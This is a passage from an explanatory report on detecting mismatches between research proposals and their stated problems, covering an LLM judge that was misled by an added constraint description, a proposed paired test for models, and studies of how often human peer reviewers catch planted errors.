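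The benchmark also measures fit only indirectly. A researcher might prefer one proposal because its question is more important, even if both would answer their questions equally well. A model could therefore do badly on TASTE and still detect that a proposal's data leave out the people the proposal is about.

### When the judge knows too much

Li and colleagues found that trying to correct a lenient judge by telling it what to look for can go badly wrong. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. The answers were to their paired scenarios, which came in versions with and without a hidden constraint.

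When the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded every response correctly. Li and colleagues then added a description of the constraint, using the same description for both versions of a scenario. The judge still graded all 360 answers correctly for prompts where the constraint applied. Of the 120 answers to prompts where it didn't apply, 96 were correct, but the judge marked 95 of those 96 wrong.

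An evaluator who trusted those grades would have concluded that the models were right less than 1% of the time on these prompts, when they were actually right 80% of the time. The evaluator would also have thought the models were applying a constraint that didn't exist, when it was the judge that applied it.

An automated judge told to watch for social media data that leave out offline residents might reject every proposal that uses social media, including one for teenagers who spend hours a day on it. A test that contained only proposals for offline residents would not reveal this error.

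### A paired test for proposals

Li and colleagues' design could be adapted to proposals. What follows is a suggestion, since nobody seems to have tried it on them.

The tester, not the model, writes the problem statement, in two versions that differ in one fact. In one version, residents of underserved communities often have limited access to digital platforms, and in the other they often have excellent access. The model writes many solutions to each version, each in a new conversation. If it takes the fact into account, its choice of data should differ between the versions.

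Selectivity can measure the change. It equals p_A − p_R, where p_A is the share of solutions that avoid relying on social media when access is limited, and p_R is the same share when access is excellent. The table shows three invented models that each write 50 solutions to each version.

| Invented model | Avoids social media, limited access | Avoids social media, excellent access | Selectivity with 95% margin of error |
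|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 50 (24%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.04 ± 0.16 |
| B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.10 ± 0.14 |
| C | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.80 ± 0.12 |

Model A relies on social media in 76% of its solutions for people who are often offline, with no sign that the fact about access affects its choice. That fact clearly affects Model C's choice. A test that used only the first version would rate B and C equally, at 90%, although B mostly avoids social media regardless of the problem statement.

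B's low selectivity is less serious than it would be for the car wash. Driving to the car wash to buy a gift card is unnecessary, but avoiding social media can be reasonable even when residents use it. The office's call records might suit both versions, in which case a model that always chose them would have a selectivity of zero without writing a mismatched proposal. Evaluations should therefore report p_A alongside selectivity.

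A stricter test would make each kind of data the wrong choice in one version. The second statement could say that residents are easy to reach online but rarely answer the phone or the door. A model that always chose call records would then fail half the test. But the two statements would differ in more than one fact, so it would be harder to tell which fact had changed the model's choice.

A solution might suit the first version well by using social media for residents who are online and home visits for everyone else. The person or language model coding the solutions should therefore list each data source and the people it is supposed to represent. They should do this without seeing the problem statement or knowing which fact the test is about, given what happened to the judge that knew the constraint.

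The choice of data would change somewhat by chance, or because any edit to a prompt can affect the output. Li and colleagues controlled for this by adding irrelevant details to some prompts, such as the color of a couch's fabric. A third version of the New York statement could mention that many residents live in older buildings. If that detail changed the choice of data as much as the fact about access did, the model would be reacting to the wording and not to what the fact implies.

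Fifty solutions per version are enough to separate A from C, but not to tell whether B responds to the fact at all. That would take about 100 per version if B's rates stayed the same. Results from one problem statement would also be weak evidence about others, so a serious test would need many pairs, with different target populations and kinds of data. Somebody also has to choose the fact to reverse, so the test can measure how well a model handles a known risk but can't find a mismatch that nobody has thought of.

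## How well human experts detect mismatches

Emmerson and colleagues expected that a human expert would probably have caught the problem with the New York proposal's data. The three of them, experts themselves, did find the mismatch and described it in their paper, but they were looking for weaknesses in proposals they knew a language model had written. Their blind reviewer read the proposals under more ordinary conditions, but they don't report what that reviewer thought of this one. Their scoring criteria require two or three sentences of explanation with each score, so if the reviewer wrote those explanations, someone could still check whether the reviewer noticed the mismatch.

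### Faults that reviewers name

Experts have noticed unsuitable data in other proposals. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers write 298 blind reviews of proposals for improving language models' results through better prompts. Reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. Human experts wrote some of the proposals and an AI system wrote the rest, and a language model rewrote them all in one style before the review. Si, Yang and Hashimoto later drew on these proposals for their trial of finished projects.

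To find common complaints, the researchers had Claude 3.5 group the main points of the reviews, then checked the groups by hand. Three of the seven weaknesses they list for the AI ideas are close to objective drift.

One kind of mismatch is the misuse of datasets. A reviewer pointed out that one plan treated a dataset as questions and answers when it contained only statements. Another plan was supposed to show the value of considering several perspectives, but it used test questions that seem to have a single correct interpretation. A third tested code security on ordinary programming exercises. In each case the data are easy to get but can't show what the project set out to show.

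Some plans also rest on unrealistic assumptions. One relied on a model to flag its own false statements. A reviewer of a different plan wrote that some assumptions were unlikely to hold, "especially when low-resource languages and less represented cultures are included." The New York proposal drew a similar objection because it assumed that a method suited to well-documented people would also work for people who leave few records.

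Reviewers also complained of weak motivation. One saw no clear reason why a method meant to make answers more factual would do so. Such a complaint can mean that the method addresses a different problem, or only that it addresses the right problem badly.

The other four weaknesses are vague instructions, missing or unsuitable comparisons, heavy demands on resources, and neglect of established practice. These make a project harder to carry out or learn from, but most don't change what the project is about.

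Si and colleagues give no counts for any of the seven, and nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed. When other researchers carried out some of the ideas, they discovered datasets that lacked the necessary labels, and one that did not exist. Someone could easily check whether the reviewers of the written proposals had already named those faults.

*AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, asked reviewers about fit more directly. The study used eight projects, each with a background and goal written by an expert. A human researcher and three AI assistants (mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) each wrote a one-page plan for every project, making 32 in all. Four of the paper's authors scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. One criterion was whether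 the methods suited the scientific goal. A score of 2 meant the methods were "mismatched or poorly motivated," and a 1 meant they were incorrect, unworkable or irrelevant.

| Criterion | AI-written plans | Human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Methods suit the goal | 3.46 | 3.72 |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | 3.24 | 3.31 |
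| Average | 3.51 | 3.52 |

The human plans had their largest lead on fit, but with only eight projects, a lead of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. The averages could also hide plans that missed their goals completely, which matter most here. A mean of 3.46 could come from plans that were all acceptable, or from many good ones and a few complete misses, and Liu and colleagues don't say how many plans scored 2 or lower. The overall scores were nearly tied partly because a few human plans were thin. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one human plan, on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4.

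The reviewers mentioned irrelevant or nonsensical methods and tools, unrealistic timelines, and machine learning buzzwords, including a language-model step that seemed tacked on. However, they were explaining why they thought an AI had written a plan, not listing its faults. Their reasons were also inconsistent. For the same plan, a feature that suggested a human author to one reviewer suggested an AI to another. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans."

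### What overall scores reflect

An office that asks experts to score proposals needs to know whether a mismatch would lower the score. In Si and colleagues' study, each reviewer's overall score mostly followed their excitement score.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Share of variation in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.85 | 73% |
| Novelty | 0.73 | 53% |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.64 | 41% |
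| Feasibility | 0.10 | 1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The shares add up to more than 100% because the criteria overlap. For example, reviewers who found an idea novel usually also found it exciting.

Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so reviewers saw differences in feasibility but gave them almost no weight. This has limited bearing on objective drift, because a proposal can be feasible without addressing its stated problem. The New York proposal would probably have scored well on feasibility, since collecting social media posts is feasible. Expected effectiveness, which reviewers did take into account, is closer to whether a solution fits its problem.

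In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewers also linked to earlier papers to show that a method wasn't new. Novelty matters in research, but it matters little to a city office, and searching for earlier work leaves reviewers less time to ask who is in the data.

Reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one AI conference and 71.9% at another. Si and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on ideas to the lack of results, which leaves reviewers more to imagine. Each idea also had only two to four reviewers, so a "group" was often one person.

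Experts do share some standards. One of the researchers picked the best of the AI system's ideas by hand, and blind reviewers gave these an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the system itself ranked highest. Screening by one person can therefore somewhat raise the scores other experts give, though the gain could partly be luck, and nobody knows whether a better fit between proposal and problem contributed to it.

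Even one person's opinion of an idea changes over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in their own fields on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was based on a recent published paper and was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that any idea would be repeated.

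On average, the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The changes in individual scores are more of a concern. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. From this, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a single rating has a typical error of 1.585 points. The difference between two ratings contains the error of both, which makes it larger by a factor of √2, and 95% of such errors fall within 1.96 times that:

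1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4

If a researcher scores an idea 7 one month and 4 the next, the drop is within the normal range of error. The researcher may have noticed a serious flaw the second time, but nobody could tell from the scores.

One of the study's eight more specific criteria was applicability, which the established scale that Zhang and colleagues adapted defines as how clearly an idea applies to the stated problem. This comes close to a rating for objective drift. Applicability had the strongest association with overall quality, which suggests that researchers care about it a lot. But its reliability was only 0.42, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 0.65). Reliability is low when nearly everyone gives similar scores, which may have happened here because the repeated idea came from a published paper and most researchers may have found it applicable. An idea that plainly missed its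 problem might get more consistent ratings.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to favor the kinds of ideas that people had liked. The ideas it selected for the second round scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea gained even more, although it had not changed. Without the repeated idea, the researchers could have mistaken the higher scores for progress. An office that asks its experts whether a new prompt has improved its proposals could make the same mistake, unless it includes an old proposal among the new ones.

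### Experiments with planted errors

A deeper limitation of ratings is that nobody can observe the true quality of new work at the time of review, as Boudreau (2026) explains in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, in a synthesis of 52 experiments on peer review. Two reviewers who agree may both be wrong, and when they disagree there is no known correct answer to check them against.

An experimenter can put known errors into a manuscript and count how many the reviewers report. This gives a detection rate, which is the relevant measure for mismatches. A reviewer's general enthusiasm or strictness matters much less here, because a strict reviewer who overlooks an error still gets no credit for it.

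In the best-known experiment of this kind, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to receive training or not. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers read up to three articles, each containing nine major and five minor errors that the experimenters had added. On average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

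An earlier experiment at the same journal had similar results. Its 221 reviewers noticed an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% noticed none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found. Training doesn't seem to help much either, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reviews several such trials.

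These detection rates are alarming, but reviewers can stop bad papers more reliably than the rates suggest. A reviewer who has found three major errors has enough reason to recommend rejection and may not look for the other six. Boudreau finds that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and rejects the view that it is highly ineffective. A proposal whose only fault is one serious mismatch is harder to stop, because a reviewer who misses the mismatch has no other fault to reject it for.

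Errors of omission seem to be especially hard to find. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study in which reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions of information.

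Proposals usually leave their data preconditions unstated. The New York proposal never claims that offline residents post on social media, so a reviewer has no false sentence to object to. But its problem statement does mention offline residents, which makes the mismatch easier to detect than in the proposal for a multilingual assistant, whose problem statement doesn't mention digital access.

It is unclear how far the *BMJ* results apply to project proposals. A medical article is long and technical, and a reviewer has to check dozens of details. The New York proposal is only two paragraphs long, so reviewers might do much better. But journal reviewers expect to find errors in methods, while a manager reading a proposal may be thinking mostly about costs and benefits.

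Nobody seems to have planted a mismatch in a project proposal and counted how many human experts noticed it. There isn't much evidence of this kind even for journals. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomized trials, and only two used manuscripts with planted errors.

Such an experiment would be easy to run, because the pair of problem statements suggested for testing models would also work for reviewers. Half of the reviewers would read the DeepSeek-V3 proposal unchanged, and half would read it with "excellent" access in place of "limited." Both groups would list its main weaknesses without any hint about what to look for. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second objected that the data would leave residents out, the 45-point difference would be good evidence that reviewers had noticed the conflict and weren't just objecting to social media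 data in general.

### Whether appeal and polish lower scrutiny

Mismatched proposals from language models are usually well written, and reviewers might read good prose less critically. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* summarizes the closest experimental evidence, a trial that used two versions of a fabricated medical paper. The treatment under study made a difference in one version but not in the other. Science News' *Journal bias* adds that both versions contained five subtle errors and that more than 200 reviewers took part.

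A positive result cut the number of errors reviewers found roughly in half, from an average of 0.85 in the version reporting no difference to 0.41 in the positive version. Reviewers also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 compared with 7.53), even though the two methods sections were identical.

A proposal has no results yet, but its promised outcomes may sway readers in a similar way. In DeepSeek-V3's proposal, all residents would be informed and engaged, and a reader who likes that prospect may be slower to ask how the data would make it possible. This is an analogy, because the trial changed the finding, not the quality of the writing.

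Evidence about the writing itself is weaker and can be read in two ways. In Zhang and colleagues' study, clarity was almost as strongly associated with overall quality as applicability was. Researchers may have rewarded ideas for being well expressed, or the clearer ideas may have been better. Si and colleagues' reviews can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because their study deliberately gave all the proposals the same style.

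In the physics study, human reviewers sometimes suspected that an AI had written a plan because it was "too clean". They rated the AI-written plans slightly higher for clarity but not overall, whereas the study's AI reviewers rated them about a point higher overall.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of reviewers judging a proposal's presentation separately from its chance of success. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI-written research proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 12.5 points higher than the human papers for presentation but 9 points lower for expected success.

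But the blinding was only partly successful. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, and this suspicion may have led them to rate a plan's chances lower. A manager at a city office might not suspect AI, particularly if a colleague sent the draft under their own name. To measure the effect of polish, someone would have to give reviewers the same mismatched proposal in rough and in fluent prose, and count how many noticed the mismatch in each.

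### Which experts know which facts

Boudreau argues that experts with different training pay attention to different parts of a submission, so two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts because each has noticed something real. If so, adding a reviewer with different expertise should help more than adding another with the same expertise.

Suppose that half of the mismatches in a set of proposals require technical knowledge to notice, and the other half require knowledge of the service and its users. Each reviewer has one of these kinds of knowledge, and independently catches 60% of the mismatches that require it and none of the others. One reviewer then catches 30% of all the mismatches, about the same rate as in the *BMJ* experiment.

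| Invented panel | Mismatches caught |
|---|---|
| One technical reviewer | 30% |
| Two technical reviewers | 42% |
| Three technical reviewers | 47% |
| One technical reviewer and one member of the outreach staff | 60% |
| Two technical reviewers and one member of the outreach staff | 72% |

This panel can't catch more than 50% of the mismatches, however many technical reviewers join it. Real reviewers' knowledge overlaps, so the contrast would be less extreme in practice. But reviewers with similar backgrounds may also miss the same things, which would make each additional one less useful than the table implies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes.

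For the New York office, a technical reviewer would know that collecting more posts doesn't reduce coverage error. The reviewer might also see a weakness in the internal records, since a model trained on answered calls gets no data about people who never pick up. But only the staff can say whether they log unanswered calls, how often phone numbers are wrong, and whether anyone would have time to follow the model's advice.

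Residents know what "limited access to digital platforms" means in practice. It could mean having no device, or it could mean reading social media every day on a phone with too little data for a long application form. In the second case, the objection to the social media data would be much weaker. Residents can therefore show that a proposal is sound when outside experts would reject it, as well as identify a bad one. They could also say whether they would ever post about a city service, and whether lack of information is what stops them from applying.

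Emmerson and colleagues similarly argue that, among the people who scope projects, public agencies often lack the technical knowledge to judge a method, while technologists often neglect the constraints of the social problem. They describe real scoping as a collaboration between the two groups and suggest that future systems include people in scoping. Their own system worked alone, so they have no results on whether including people would reduce mismatches.

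Evidence that participation helps is otherwise mostly anecdotal, like the account of the wildlife rangers who needed better shoes and guns more than AI. Such cases show that people on the ground can know a decisive fact, but not how often consulting them reveals one or how often it adds demands that pull a project away from its purpose. Testing whether participation helps would require similar proposals, some reviewed with staff and residents and some without, and a count of the mismatches that remained in each group. Boudreau's synthesis offers some indirect support. He finds that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know, and that many other interventions change reviewers' behavior without changing their judgments much. But the experiments he covers took place at journals, conferences and funding agencies, where every reviewer is some kind of researcher.

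Averaging a mixed panel's scores can also hide what one member knows. Suppose three technical reviewers each give the New York proposal a 4 out of 5, and a resident who knows that few of her neighbors ever post anything gives it a 1. The average is a respectable 3.25, and a manager who sees only that number won't learn of her objection. The panel would do better to write down each objection and check it, in this case by asking some of the neighbors.
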